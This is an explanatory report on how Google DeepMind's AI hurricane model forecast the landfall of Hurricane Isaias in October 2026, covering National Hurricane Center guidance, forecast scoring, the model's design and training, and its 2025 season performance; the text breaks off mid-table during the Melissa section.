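# Google DeepMind's forecast of Hurricane Isaias, October 2026

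## What happened, and how hurricane forecasts are made and scored

Hurricane Isaias, the first hurricane of the 2026 Atlantic season, made landfall near Destin in the Florida Panhandle on the evening of 9 October 2026 as a Category 2 storm. (A different Hurricane Isaias struck North Carolina in 2020; the lists of names are reused every six years.) Earlier that week, computer models disagreed about where it would land. Physics-based models, which predict the weather by solving equations for the motion, heat and moisture of the air, at first forecast a track toward southeastern Louisiana. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reported for the US broadcaster NPR that a model from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, predicted landfall in the western Panhandle from the start. The DeepMind model is an AI weather model, a neural network that has learned from past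 weather how the atmosphere changes from one state to the next. The National Hurricane Center (NHC), the US government office that issues official forecasts and warnings for Atlantic and eastern Pacific hurricanes, gave it extra weight. Forecasters took notice partly because the conventional models missed by so much. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reported that the two main physics-based systems predicted landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. The AI model was also only in its second season, and new hurricane models usually take years to refine.

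### What the NHC issues

The NHC issues a new official forecast every six hours while a storm lasts. Each forecast gives the position of the storm's centre and its maximum sustained wind at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. Each cycle starts at 0000, 0600, 1200 or 1800 Universal Time (UTC), and the NHC releases the forecast package three hours later (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026, *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*). A "12-hour forecast" therefore reaches the public nine hours before the time it applies to.

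The package includes a public advisory giving the storm's position and strength and the watches and warnings in force, along with maps and tables of wind probabilities. It also includes a technical forecast discussion, in which the forecaster on duty explains the reasoning. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026), issued at 4 a.m. Central time on 8 October, is typical. It covers the latest aircraft measurements, the weather systems steering the storm, the disagreement among the models and the aids the forecaster preferred, and ends with a table of forecast positions and winds. Discussions are valuable evidence about Isaias because forecasters wrote them before anyone knew the outcome. When a storm threatens land, the NHC adds intermediate public advisories between the full ones, and it can issue a special advisory if something unexpected happens.

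The NHC issues a watch when dangerous conditions are possible in an area and a warning when it expects them. It aims to issue a watch about 48 hours before storm surge (seawater that the storm pushes onto normally dry land) or tropical-storm-force winds first arrive, and a warning about 36 hours before. These conditions can reach the coast well ahead of the storm's centre. The physics-based models ran late on Isaias, which was serious because a forecaster who had simply followed one running 24 hours slow could have lost two-thirds of the lead time that a warning is meant to give.

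### From many models to one forecast

Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center (NHC) call the output of all their models "guidance". The center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models* (2026) lists several dozen pieces of guidance, which fall into a few families.

Global physics-based models divide the whole atmosphere into a grid and use equations to calculate how it changes every few minutes. The two mentioned most often are the American Global Forecast System (GFS), with grid points about 13 km apart, and the model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, at about 9 km. They are good at predicting the large-scale pattern of highs, lows and troughs that steers a hurricane, but their grids are too coarse to represent the storm's core well, because the strongest winds there blow in a narrow ring. Cangialosi rates these models good for track and unsuitable for intensity in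 *What the Models Do and What they Don’t Do*, a set of NHC training slides.

The Hurricane Analysis and Forecast System (HAFS) is a US government model built to fix that weakness. It covers the storm with a fine grid, with points about 2 km apart, inside a coarser grid of 5 or 6 km. The NHC gets two versions, A and B. According to the slides, this kind of model is good for intensity and less good for track. Statistical models, which need little computing power, contain little or no physics and base their forecasts on how past storms behaved in similar conditions.

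An ensemble is a set of forecasts of the same storm, made from slightly different starting points or random inputs. The GFS ensemble has 31 members and the European one has 50. The forecast is probably reliable if the members stay close together, but not if they spread out along 300 miles of coast. Forecasters look at this spread and also use the average of the members as a single track.

AI models are the newest family, and the NHC first used them in live operations in 2025. Like the physics-based models, they start from an estimate of the current atmosphere, but they predict how it will change using relationships learned from decades of past weather, which takes far less computing. DeepMind's model appears in NHC discussions as GDMI, the code for the track and intensity aid that the NHC makes from the mean of a 50-member ensemble. Its grid spacing is 28 km, coarser than that of any physics-based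 model described above, so fine detail can't explain its accuracy. Wallace Hogsett, then the NHC's science and operations officer, argued in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026) that AI and physics-based models complement each other because they make different kinds of errors.

The GFS run that starts at 1200 UTC finishes at about 1600, an hour after the official forecast for that cycle has gone out. The NHC therefore takes the previous run, from 0600, and shifts the whole forecast to match its six-hour position to the storm's actual position at 1200. Forecasters call the result an interpolated model, hence the final "I" in GDMI. The shift corrects the starting position and intensity but not the steering winds, so a model that turns the storm the wrong way still does so afterward.

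**Consensus aids** combine several models into one forecast. The simplest kind is a plain average, which works because errors in different directions partly cancel. It helps much less when most members share an error. In 2026 the NHC's plain track average, TVCN, had six members: GDMI and five aids from physics-based models. If all five physics-based aids put a storm 60 miles too far west and GDMI had it exactly right, the average would still be 50 miles too far west.

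The HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA), developed through the federal Hurricane Forecast Improvement Program (HFIP), is more elaborate. *A Description of the Real-Time HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA)* (Simon, Penny and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that gives the input models unequal weights, learned from a set of past "training" forecasts, and tries to remove each model's usual bias. In a simplified, invented example, three models put a storm 60, 30 and 0 miles west of a town, so the plain average is 30 miles west. Past forecasts show that the first model tends to run 20 miles too far west, so its 60 is corrected to 40. If the models' weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the corrected consensus is 0.2 × 40 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.5 × 0, or 17 miles west. In the real forecasts for 2015, the European model and the GFS ensemble mean had the largest track weights.

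Forecasters relied on both GDMI and HCCA for Isaias, and agreement between the two means less if GDMI is one of HCCA's inputs. In April 2026, CIRA's *New Publication* (2026), a notice from a Colorado State University institute that works with the NHC, described continuing work to add DeepMind's model to HCCA and the plain averages. On 4 June, the National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models* (2026) listed eleven inputs for HCCA. GDMI was not among them, though it was already in the plain averages for track and intensity. By 22 October the center had added GDMI as a twelfth input, but the list doesn't give the date of the change. HCCA may therefore have included DeepMind's forecasts when Isaias was in the Gulf, so it's safest not to treat the two as independent.

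The forecaster decides the official track after comparing the aids' tracks and considering which aids have done well lately and which have a reason to be wrong. The previous official track also matters. Models can jump from one run to the next, and people deciding whether to evacuate can't use a forecast that swings back and forth, so forecasters tend to move the official track gradually. NHC director Michael Brennan told Meszaros that this continuity is a large part of what the human adds. Cangialosi and colleagues found that in 2023–25, official four- and five-day Atlantic track forecasts did change less from cycle to cycle than those of the GFS, the European model, the UK model or HCCA. In Discussion 7, the forecaster kept the new Isaias track very close to the previous one and leaned toward GDMI and HCCA, explaining that these had been the NHC's best track aids that year.

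### The starting picture

Every forecast, physics-based or AI, starts from a complete description of the atmosphere, with the wind, temperature, pressure and moisture at each point of the grid. Instruments measure only some of this. Satellites cover most of the globe but often measure indirectly, and weather balloons go up twice a day from fixed stations. Aircraft also observe hurricanes, using radar and dropsondes, which are instrument packages that measure the air as they fall.

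Data assimilation combines these scattered measurements into a full estimate of the state of the atmosphere. It usually starts with a short forecast from the previous run as a first guess and moves that guess toward the measurements. How far it moves depends on the likely size of the errors in the guess and in the measurements. If the first guess for the wind at some point is 50 knots, a dropsonde measures 60, and the guess has three times the error variance of the dropsonde, the measurement gets three-quarters of the weight and the new value is 57.5 knots. A real system does this for millions of values together and also spreads each correction to neighbouring points and related quantities.

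Centres use different methods to do this, so they get different starting pictures from the same observations. The hurricane specialist Bryan Norcross told Kearney (2026), in *How AI could help save lives this hurricane season*, that the European Centre's is the gold standard and that DeepMind and most other AI developers use it. The AI model therefore depends on the older kind of forecasting for its first step. So when DeepMind's model and the European physics-based model disagreed about Isaias, the disagreement probably came more from how each projected the weather forward than from the starting picture.

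Cangialosi and colleagues found that official Atlantic track forecasts in 2021–25 were more accurate at every range when US coastal watches or warnings were in effect. They believe the extra aircraft data explain the difference.

### Scoring the track

After the season, NHC specialists review all the data for each storm and produce a "best track", a smoothed record of where the centre was and how strong the winds were. Final forecast scores are based on that record, so any score published within days of a landfall is provisional.

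Track error is the shortest distance over the Earth's surface between the forecast position of the storm's centre and its best-track position at the same time. Forecasters usually give it in nautical miles, each about 1.15 ordinary miles. For 2020–24, the average error of official Atlantic forecasts was 34 nautical miles at 24 hours, 59 at 48 hours, 90 at 72 hours and 185 at 120 hours. Some storms are easier to forecast than others, so the NHC also measures skill, the percentage by which a forecast's error is lower than that of a crude baseline called CLIPER5, which uses only the storm's recent motion and the behaviour of past storms. The baseline's average 48-hour error for the same years was 203 nautical miles, which gives the official forecast a skill of (203 − 59) / 203, or 71%. A fair comparison between two models must also use the same storms and forecast times for both, because otherwise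 one model's storms may have been easier to forecast.

Track error is a single distance, so it doesn't show whether a forecast was wrong about where a storm would hit or when, a difference that matters a great deal to people on the coast. Suppose a hurricane is moving due north at 12 mph toward a coast that runs east to west, and will hit town T at noon. Forecast A has the right speed but puts the whole path 60 miles too far west. Forecast B has the right path but puts the storm 60 miles behind its true position. Both have a track error of 60 miles when the storm reaches the coast, but forecast A has it hitting the wrong town at noon, while forecast B has it reaching T at 5 p.m., five hours late.

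Cross-track error is the part of the track error to the side of the storm's path, and along-track error is the part ahead or behind. Forecast A's error is all cross-track, and forecast B's is all along-track. Most real errors are a mixture. Over short distances the two parts combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, so 36 miles across and 48 miles along make a track error of 60 miles. For Isaias, the physics-based models made both kinds of error, with forecasts that were too far west and too slow.

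Lowry had raised this point a year earlier in Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025). He observed that DeepMind's model had the lowest overall track error for Erin through three days but missed the timing of the storm's crucial turn out to sea, which HCCA forecast better. Cross-track and along-track errors together make up the total distance, so his explanation, that the model may have kept the total small while allowing larger errors in both parts, can't be quite right for any one forecast position. But the average error over a whole storm can easily be low even when the forecasts around one decisive turn are poor. Scores for whole ensembles, such as the fair energy score, also take the spread of the members into account.

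The NHC uses these errors to draw the forecast cone on its maps. It puts a circle around each forecast position, large enough to hold two-thirds of its official errors from the previous five years, and then encloses the area that the circles sweep out (National Hurricane Center, 2026). In 2026 the Atlantic circles had radii of 39 nautical miles at 24 hours, 62 at 48, 95 at 72 and 200 at 120. The centre of a storm should fall outside any one circle about a third of the time. The cone shows only the likely track of the centre, and wind, surge and rain reach well beyond it. Its size is also the same for every storm in a season, so it doesn't widen when the models disagree, as they did over Isaias. In 2026 the NHC began testing an experimental version that replaces the circles with ellipses, which are sized separately for along-track and cross-track error and are large enough to hold the centre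 90% of the time.

### Scoring the strength

Intensity is a storm's maximum sustained surface wind, which the NHC defines as a one-minute average. Intensity error is the difference between the forecast and best-track winds, whichever is higher. The Saffir-Simpson scale sorts hurricanes into five categories by this one number:

| Class | Knots | Miles per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Tropical storm (below the scale) | 34–63 | 39–73 |
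| Category 1 | 64–82 | 74–95 |
| Category 2 | 83–95 | 96–110 |
| Category 3 | 96–112 | 111–129 |
| Category 4 | 113–136 | 130–156 |
| Category 5 | 137 or more | 157 or more |

Hurricanes of Category 3 and above count as major. The scale leaves out surge, rainfall and the size of the storm, so a large Category 2 hurricane can do more harm than a small Category 3.

The categories are also narrow relative to forecast errors. From 2020 to 2024, official intensity forecasts in the Atlantic were off by an average of about 7 knots at 24 hours and 10 knots at 48 hours. In Discussion 7, the National Hurricane Center forecast that Isaias would peak at 95 knots, the top of Category 2, so it could have become a major hurricane with a forecast error smaller than the 24-hour average. EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026) reports landfall winds of 105 mph,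 or about 90 knots.

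## How Google DeepMind's cyclone model works

GDMI, one of the two aids the NHC leaned toward for Isaias, comes from WeatherNext, a family of Google neural networks. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues), published in *Nature* on 6 August 2026, two months before the storm, describes the cyclone version, WeatherNext Cyclones. Four of the paper's authors work at the NHC and others at Colorado State University and the UK Met Office, so it isn't an independent evaluation.

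Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) first introduced the underlying network as a general weather model in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, and called the method a functional generative network (FGN). The supplement to the Nature paper confirms that WeatherNext Cyclones has the same design, with extra outputs for tropical cyclones. Adding these outputs left the ordinary weather forecasts about as good as before.

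### One six-hour step

The model represents the atmosphere on a grid of roughly a million points worldwide, spaced a quarter of a degree (about 28 km) apart. Each point has values for temperature, humidity, wind (including vertical motion) and the height of the pressure surface at 13 levels, from near the ground to about 20 km up. The model also includes air temperature, wind, pressure and sea temperature at the surface.

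Each run of the network takes two of these pictures, the current one and the one from six hours earlier, and produces the picture six hours ahead. The program then feeds that result back in and runs the network again. A full 15-day forecast requires 60 runs, which together take about a minute on one of Google's AI chips.

The network's encoder passes the grid values to a coarser mesh of about 41,000 points spread evenly around the globe. Twenty-four layers of computation combine information between mesh points, and a decoder turns the result back into values on the grid. If the input includes a trough approaching the Gulf, the trained network moves the storm's low pressure the way similar patterns moved it in past weather, without using an equation for how a hurricane moves.

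The past weather used for training comes mainly from ERA5, the European Centre's reconstruction of the atmosphere, at six-hour intervals from 1979 to early 2018. DeepMind then fine-tuned the network on the Centre's operational analyses (its live estimates of the state of the atmosphere) from 2016 onward, because they resemble the model's input in real use. Most of the training covers a single six-hour step. In the last stage, the network runs up to eight steps in a row, or two days, so that training also reduces the errors that build up over successive steps.

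### From random numbers to an ensemble

Physics-based ensembles usually start each member from a slightly different state. DeepMind's members all start from the same analysis, which the model treats as exact, and differ for two other reasons.

The main one is noise. For every member, at every step, the program draws 32 random numbers and feeds them into layers throughout the network, where they slightly rescale the internal values. The effect is the same as nudging the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets:

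θ = θ* + Δε

Here θ* stands for the learned average parameters, ε for the 32 random numbers and Δ for a learned matrix that converts those numbers into a small change in the parameters. Each draw gives a slightly different network, which predicts slightly different weather. The same 32 numbers act everywhere on the globe, which keeps the differences coherent. One draw might strengthen a whole ridge of high pressure along with the winds around it, whereas separate noise at each grid point would only add unrelated variations from point to point.

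DeepMind also trained four copies of the network, each with about 180 million parameters, from different random starting values. For the regular ensemble, it runs 16 members from each copy and keeps 50 of the resulting 64. Using four copies accounts for uncertainty about whether training found the right network. The noise represents processes too small for the 28-km grid to capture, such as individual thunderstorms, whose effects grow as the forecast continues.

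This design does not directly account for uncertainty in the starting analysis. According to the journal's published *Peer Review File* (2026), a reviewer objected that an early draft of the Nature paper had suggested otherwise, and the authors agreed and corrected the text. If the analysis had put a trough over Texas in the wrong place, all 50 forecasts of Isaias would have started with that error. The spread among forecasts may still be about right on average, because training adjusts it to match actual errors. Alet and colleagues (2025) found that FGN's spread closely matched its errors for ordinary weather variables. But in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, an outside test of AI models on tropical cyclones, Chalumeau and Renard (2026) listed ensemble spread among the remaining weaknesses.

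### The training score, and why it keeps storms sharp

In training, the network makes two forecasts of the same period with different noise, and the program compares both with what happened. For any one quantity, such as the wind at one grid point, call the forecasts x₁ and x₂ and the true value y. The score, for which lower is better, is:

½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|

The first part is the average error of the two forecasts. The second gives back half the distance between them, so a pair that disagrees when the outcome really is uncertain isn't punished for it. This is the two-member case of the fair continuous ranked probability score (fair CRPS), which for N members is:

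(1/N) Σ|xₙ − y| − [1 / 2N(N − 1)] Σ|xₙ − xₘ|

The second sum runs over all pairs of members, counted in both orders. "Fair" means that the formula corrects for the size of the ensemble, so the score is right on average even with two members. DeepMind used only two in training because it preferred to use the same computing power on more weather situations rather than on more forecasts of each. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower a weighted average of the score over every variable, level and location. The fair energy score applies the same idea to storm positions, using distances on the map instead of differences between single numbers.

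The score used in training matters for hurricanes because a network that gives a single forecast and is trained to minimize average squared error tends to make them too wide and too weak. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit a town with 100-knot winds or miss it and leave 20 knots. The network does best by forecasting 60 knots, which won't happen in either case. Averaging this way at every point on a map produces a wide, weak storm instead of a compact hurricane. A compact storm forecast in slightly the wrong place scores even worse, because it counts as an error both where the forecast put the storm and where the storm actually was. Forecasters call this the double penalty.

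Under the fair CRPS, hedging no longer helps. A network that answers 60 both times always scores 40. Another network answers 100 or 20 at random, with even odds. A quarter of the time, both answers are right and the score is 0. Half the time, one is right and one is wrong, so the average error is 40, the second term subtracts 40, and the score is again 0. In the remaining quarter, both are wrong and the score is 80. Its average score is 20, half that of the hedge, so training pushes the network toward sharp storms in varying places.

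The score measures about 87 million values one at a time, so a network could do well on each of them while producing maps that make no sense as a whole. Reviewers of the Nature paper raised this concern. Alet and colleagues had suggested in 2025 that the small number of random inputs prevents this, because with only 32 numbers to vary, the easiest way to get every point right is to get the relationships between points right too. They gave no proof of this intuition, but their measurements support it. FGN's forecasts kept about as much fine detail as real analyses out to 15 days, and they also did well on averages and maximums over whole regions, which the training never scored.

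ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* reports that extra training on multi-step forecasts made an AI model's tracks substantially better but left its storms far too weak. Fine-tuning without the multi-step part kept most of the track improvement and much more of the intensity. A likely reason is that the range of possible outcomes grows as a forecast runs on, and averaging over more of them produces a weaker storm. DeepMind also trains its model on several steps, but it uses a score that discourages this averaging and gives the model separate outputs for a storm's strength.

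### Reading off the track and the strength

Those separate outputs address a problem in the analyses, where storms are too weak because the grid is too coarse for a hurricane's core. Even a network that reproduced the analyses perfectly would underestimate every major hurricane. DeMaria (2024), in *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts*, found that four AI models matched the best operational models on track in 2023 but had larger intensity errors than the simplest statistical baselines. In 2025, the European Centre's own AI model produced excellent track forecasts but had essentially no skill on intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026).

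DeepMind also trained the network on IBTrACS, an international archive of best tracks covering nearly 5,000 storms. The archive is a table and the network produces maps, so DeepMind converted the storm records into extra maps. One shows where storms are, with values that peak at each storm's centre and fall smoothly to zero far from any storm. Others give the maximum wind, the central pressure and the reach of the winds, but only within about 120 km of a centre. Cells elsewhere are blank and don't count toward the score. In effect, the network learns to estimate how strong a storm would be if its centre were at a given spot. Because storms cover very little of the globe, DeepMind gave the main cyclone outputs ten times the standard weight.

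To produce a forecast, a separate tracking program starts from the storm's reported position. At each six-hour step, it finds the matching hill on the first map, takes that as the storm's centre, and reads the other values there. The results include maximum wind and 12 wind radii, the distances that winds of 34, 50 and 64 knots reach in each of four directions. The National Hurricane Center also uses GDMI in its consensus for wind radii.

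In the paper's tests, the ensemble mean is the average of the members' storm positions and maximum winds, taken after the tracker has found each storm. This avoids the smearing that averaging the maps would cause. A mean such as GDMI still hides extremes, because if 10 of 50 members strengthen a storm rapidly, the mean rises only a little.

The model uses only the weather maps to compute the next step, so a predicted storm wind speed of 95 knots has no effect on the weather it forecasts for six hours later. One reviewer argued that the cyclone part was therefore a diagnostic attached to a global forecast, and that the draft wrongly implied the model simulated a hurricane's core. The authors accepted this and now write that the model infers a storm's strength from its surroundings.

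The same reviewer asked why DeepMind hadn't used one model to forecast the weather and another to estimate storm strength. DeepMind replied that joint training was critical because 5,000 storms are too few to learn from alone. Its experiments support a weaker claim. Training on the storm archive improved the tracks in the weather maps only marginally, and only beyond five days. The clear gain was in intensity, and it came from reading intensity off the learned outputs. So for a storm three or four days from the coast, nearly all of the model's track skill comes from forecasting the general weather well. A two-part system may also do well on intensity. *AIFS-TC* (2026) adds a simple correction to the European Centre's AI model and calls the result competitive with the best operational systems.

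### What it takes from conventional forecasting

The model depends on physics-based forecasting before, during and after each run. The European Centre produced ERA5 by combining old observations with a 2016 version of its physics-based forecasting system. The Centre also supplies the fine-tuning data and the analysis that starts each live forecast. The tracker needs the storm's current position and strength from forecasters, and specialists produced the storm archive.

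In the Nature paper's supplement, Alet and colleagues acknowledge that their model benefited, through its training data, from the same advances that improved the European ensemble over the years. A better European analysis would probably help both. The comparison with the ensemble therefore shows that a neural network can do the forecasting step better when it starts from a good estimate of current conditions, but not that it can replace the whole system.

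### Does it know any physics?

Nobody programmed the laws of motion or the conservation of energy into the model, and nothing forces its forecasts to obey them. But its training data obey them closely, and a network can't predict such data well for days ahead without learning many of the same relationships.

Several results suggest that the model has learned physical relationships in cyclones. DeepMind ran a conventional tracking program on the model's forecast weather, ignoring the special cyclone outputs. The program identifies hurricanes by a centre of low pressure with warm air above it. It found storms in nearly the same places as the cyclone outputs did, which means that the pressure, temperature and wind in the forecasts fit together around a moving storm. Chalumeau and Renard also checked the relationship between wind and central pressure, and concluded that AI models can capture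 physical relationships that stay useful well outside ordinary weather.

However, some of FGN's humidity forecasts contain faint honeycomb patterns that match the network's internal mesh and correspond to nothing in the atmosphere. During development, one trained copy produced unstable forecasts, and the team had to discard and retrain it. It is also unclear how the model gets intensity right without representing the core, where the strongest winds form. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the company's announcement of the Nature paper, calls this an open research question. The model appears to have learned a good deal of physics from examples, but nothing guarantees that its forecasts are physically realistic, and nobody can yet tell from its parameters what it has learned.

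### The test on the storms of 2023 and 2024

In their main test, Alet and colleagues forecast tropical cyclones around the world from 2023 and 2024. They used a version of the model trained on data up to the end of 2022 for the 2023 storms, and one trained on data up to the end of 2023 for the 2024 storms, so neither had trained on the storms it forecast. The main comparisons were with the mean of the European ensemble, the US hurricane model HAFS-A (only in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific) and GenCast, DeepMind's previous ensemble model. GenCast's winds are normally much too weak, so the team corrected them to make it a stronger baseline.

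The comparison followed the NHC's rules, counting a forecast only when the storm was tropical or subtropical and every model in the comparison had predicted that it would still exist. The paper acknowledges that DeepMind's ensemble mean had a built-in advantage over a single run such as HAFS-A, because random errors partly cancel in an average. But the comparison also favored the European ensemble by treating its forecasts as available after six hours, when in practice they take about twelve.

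WeatherNext Cyclones had lower track errors than all the physics-based models at every range from one to five days, and lower intensity errors at almost every range. The comparison with the hurricane models in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific used 718 one-day forecasts but only 216 five-day forecasts. Charts in Google DeepMind's announcement show that the model's average three-day errors were around 100 km for track and 11 knots for intensity.

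Five-day track errors of 230 km for DeepMind's model and 370 km for the European ensemble have circulated. These figures are plausible but unconfirmed, since the supplement plots errors by forecast range without printing the values. Particle.news' *DeepMind AI Cyclone Model Enters National Hurricane Center's Operational Workflow* reports that five-day tracks in Google's internal tests were 140 km closer to the true position than the European ensemble's, which exactly matches the difference between the two figures. The supplement also gives a gap of 100 km at the range where the ensemble's error reaches 300 km, and a larger gap at five days would be consistent with that. However, the news report repeats a company claim and gives only the difference, not the two separate errors.

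The model beat HAFS-A less consistently on intensity than on track, and HAFS-A fairly often had the smaller intensity error. Track and intensity errors were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.12 and 0.10 in an analysis done for the reviewers, so a forecaster can infer almost nothing about the accuracy of the model's winds from its accuracy on a storm's path. One reviewer made an observation more relevant to Isaias, that the model's largest track improvements seemed to come where storms changed direction. The reviewer was judging by eye from maps of individual storms, and the authors' reply didn't test the idea.

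Outside evidence also supports FGN's track forecasts. Chalumeau and Renard found that FGN had better location scores than the European ensemble for 90% of the 2025 storms they evaluated, but they listed intensity among its limitations.

### Where the "extra day" comes from

Google DeepMind says the model's three-day forecasts are as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain of one day. Researchers calculate such a gain by choosing an error size and finding how far ahead each model can forecast before its average error reaches that size. In a hypothetical example, an older model reaches 300 km at 100 hours and a new one at 127 hours, so the gain is 27 hours. On a chart of error against time, the gain is the horizontal distance between the two models' curves at that error size.

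The supplement applies the same method to the progress of older models over about a decade:

| Comparison | Error level | Gain in lead time |
|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext Cyclones over the European ensemble, track, 2023–24 | 300 km | 27 hours |
| European ensemble, 2015–24 over 2005–14, track | 300 km | about 22 hours |
| WeatherNext Cyclones over HWRF, intensity, 2023–24 | 15 knots | 40 hours |
| HWRF, 2019–24 over 2009–14, intensity | 15 knots | about 31 hours |

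The claim that the model is worth a decade of progress is based on a comparison with HWRF, an older US hurricane model that HAFS has since replaced. The authors chose HWRF for its long record, but in their tests its successor, HAFS-A, predicted storm tracks more accurately.

The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't fully support the announcement's other description of the gain, "an extra day of warning". The gain is an average over many storms, so it could be quite different for any one of them. Average track errors reach 300 km only in forecasts made several days ahead, so the 27 hours don't apply to the last day or two before landfall. The comparison is also with single forecasting systems, whereas the NHC already combines many. A better five-day forecast doesn't change when the NHC issues its warnings. At that point, a better model mostly helps it warn the right stretch of coast.

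### Versions, and which one forecast Isaias

Google, the journal's reviewers and outside researchers have used different names for closely related models. The version on Weather Lab, DeepMind's public forecast site, went live on 12 June 2025. Researchers often call it FNV3, but it is CycloneCast in the draft of the Nature paper and WeatherNext Cyclones in the published version. On 25 September 2025 DeepMind replaced the tracking program but did not change the network. The old tracker averaged values around the storm's centre, which blurred the wind radii, and the new one greatly improved them.

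According to the announcement, WeatherNext 2 is a later update that entered operation in October 2025. Elsewhere, Google lists the cyclone models as part of WeatherNext 2, so the name can mean either the update or the whole generation. WeatherNext 3 followed in August 2026. According to Google's *WeatherNext, our most advanced AI for weather*, the new model takes in live satellite images directly, starts a new forecast every hour and has 64 members. Its finest surface output has a resolution of about 5 km.

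| Version | In use from | Members |
|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext Cyclones (FNV3, CycloneCast) | June 2025 | 50, and also 1,000 in 2026 |
| WeatherNext 2 | October 2025 | 64 |
| WeatherNext 3 | August 2026 | 64 |

The 1,000-member ensemble is a larger sample from the same four networks. The larger sample helps with rare outcomes because the smallest probability above zero falls from 2% with 50 members to 0.1% with 1,000. The *Peer Review File* gives an example of a user whose precautions cost a thousandth of the loss they would prevent. For that user, a 1,000-member forecast seven days ahead was more valuable than a 50-member forecast five days ahead.

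For a mean such as GDMI, the extra members matter much less. If the forecast positions typically differ from their average by 100 km, chance shifts the mean of 50 members by about 14 km and the mean of 1,000 by about 3 km. Both shifts are too small to move a landfall from Louisiana to the Florida Panhandle.

It's less clear which network produced GDMI during Isaias. The NHC describes GDMI as the mean of 50 members, which matches the regular WeatherNext Cyclones ensemble, so that model, probably retrained on more recent data, is the most likely source. But DeepMind already gets its 50 members by running 64 and dropping 14, and it could do the same with WeatherNext 2 or 3. Neither Google nor the NHC has named the version, so the Nature paper's results are good evidence about the kind of model that forecast Isaias but may not describe the exact one.

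## 2025: the model's first hurricane season

DeepMind's experimental cyclone model went live on Weather Lab on 12 June 2025. *How we're supporting better tropical cyclone prediction with AI* (2025) described the site as a research tool and referred users to their national weather agencies for official warnings. NHC forecasters could already see the live predictions. Four months later, as Melissa approached Jamaica, one of them called AI models the season's best track guidance, and the official intensity forecast was closest to DeepMind's.

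### How the NHC tested and adopted it

Before the season started, the NHC had tested the model on the 2022 to 2024 hurricane seasons with good results, according to Local 10. Kate Musgrave's team at CIRA, a Colorado State institute, had also found the model at least as skilful as the best operational models for track and intensity, and wanted to see whether real-time forecasts would confirm that. A live season is a stricter test than past storms, because nobody can train or adjust a model on storms that haven't happened yet.

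At first the NHC didn't use the model in its official forecasts. On 26 June the Florida television station WJXT reported that the NHC was only evaluating it (*National Hurricane Center teams up with Google AI to improve hurricane forecasts*, 2025). GDMI wasn't available for the first two Atlantic storms, Andrea and Barry, or for the first five in the eastern Pacific.

By mid-July a research agreement between Google and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the NHC's parent agency, had formalized the arrangement. CDO Magazine's *NOAA, Google DeepMind Partner to Improve Hurricane Forecasting with AI* (2025) covered the partnership. NOAA says that under the agreement, Google runs Weather Lab and sends the NHC forecasts in near real time, while NOAA evaluates each new or updated model and gives Google feedback. The work involves the NHC's technology branch and its hurricane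 specialists, who write the forecasts and also help judge the model.

Neither side announced when the model became official guidance. Hogsett told the National Weather Service that forecasters began using the new AI systems during the season, as they gained experience with them. *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) noted that some AI models didn't always arrive in time for routine use, but singled out DeepMind's as very useful.

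### Erin: a good average and a badly timed turn

The model was influencing official tracks by 12 August, two months after its release. Erin was then a 40-knot tropical storm in the open Atlantic. In the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Erin Discussion Number 6* (2025), the forecaster placed the new track closest to HCCA and Google's model, on the southern side of the guidance. The forecast called for Erin to become a 100-knot hurricane in five days. Erin reached Category 5 after its winds increased by 75 knots in 24 hours, according to Reinhart's NHC slides, *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*.

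James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, scored the models' forecasts of Erin after the storm. In his results, published by Local 10, DeepMind's GDMI had the lowest average errors for track and intensity through 72 hours. Beyond that, the physics-based HAFS was more accurate on both. NOAA also credits experimental versions of HAFS with one of the first successful simulations of Erin's extreme strengthening.

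The track averages did not show the mistake Lowry pointed out, the badly timed turn out to sea. Many other models made the same mistake, though HCCA did better despite a larger average error.

A model can be more accurate than another on average even if it forecasts a storm's turn much worse. In an invented example, two models each make 30 forecasts. Model A is 20 miles more accurate than model B in the 24 forecasts for the storm's steady westward run, and 60 miles less accurate in the six around the turn. Model A is still 4 miles more accurate on average, although model B would have been more useful to people on the coast. Lowry showed the problem on maps but gave no separate figures for cross-track and along-track error, so it's hard to tell how large DeepMind's mistake was.

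He also worried about rapid intensification, which the NHC defines as a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots in 24 hours. A model trained to minimize its errors might smooth out such jumps. DeepMind's training score discourages that kind of averaging, but one storm wasn't enough to show whether this worked in live forecasts.

### Melissa: seven days from formation to landfall

Melissa formed in the Caribbean on 21 October and struck Jamaica on 28 October as a Category 5 hurricane. Its 160-knot winds tied the Atlantic record for a landfall. Reinhart gives preliminary counts of 45 deaths in Jamaica and 43 in Haiti. The NHC's bulletins show how its intensity forecast developed:

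| Bulletin (Eastern time) | Days before landfall | Winds at the time | Highest winds forecast | DeepMind's ensemble, as the forecaster described it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 October, 11 a.m. | 7 | 45 knots | 70 knots | Most members stay in the Caribbean |
| 23 October, 5 p.m. | 5 | 40 knots | 125 knots | All 50 reach Category 3 or higher |
| 25 October, 11 a.m. | 3 | 60 knots | 135 knots | About 40 of 50 reach Category 5 |
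| 25 October, 11 p.m. | 2½ | 100 knots | 140 knots | Not mentioned |

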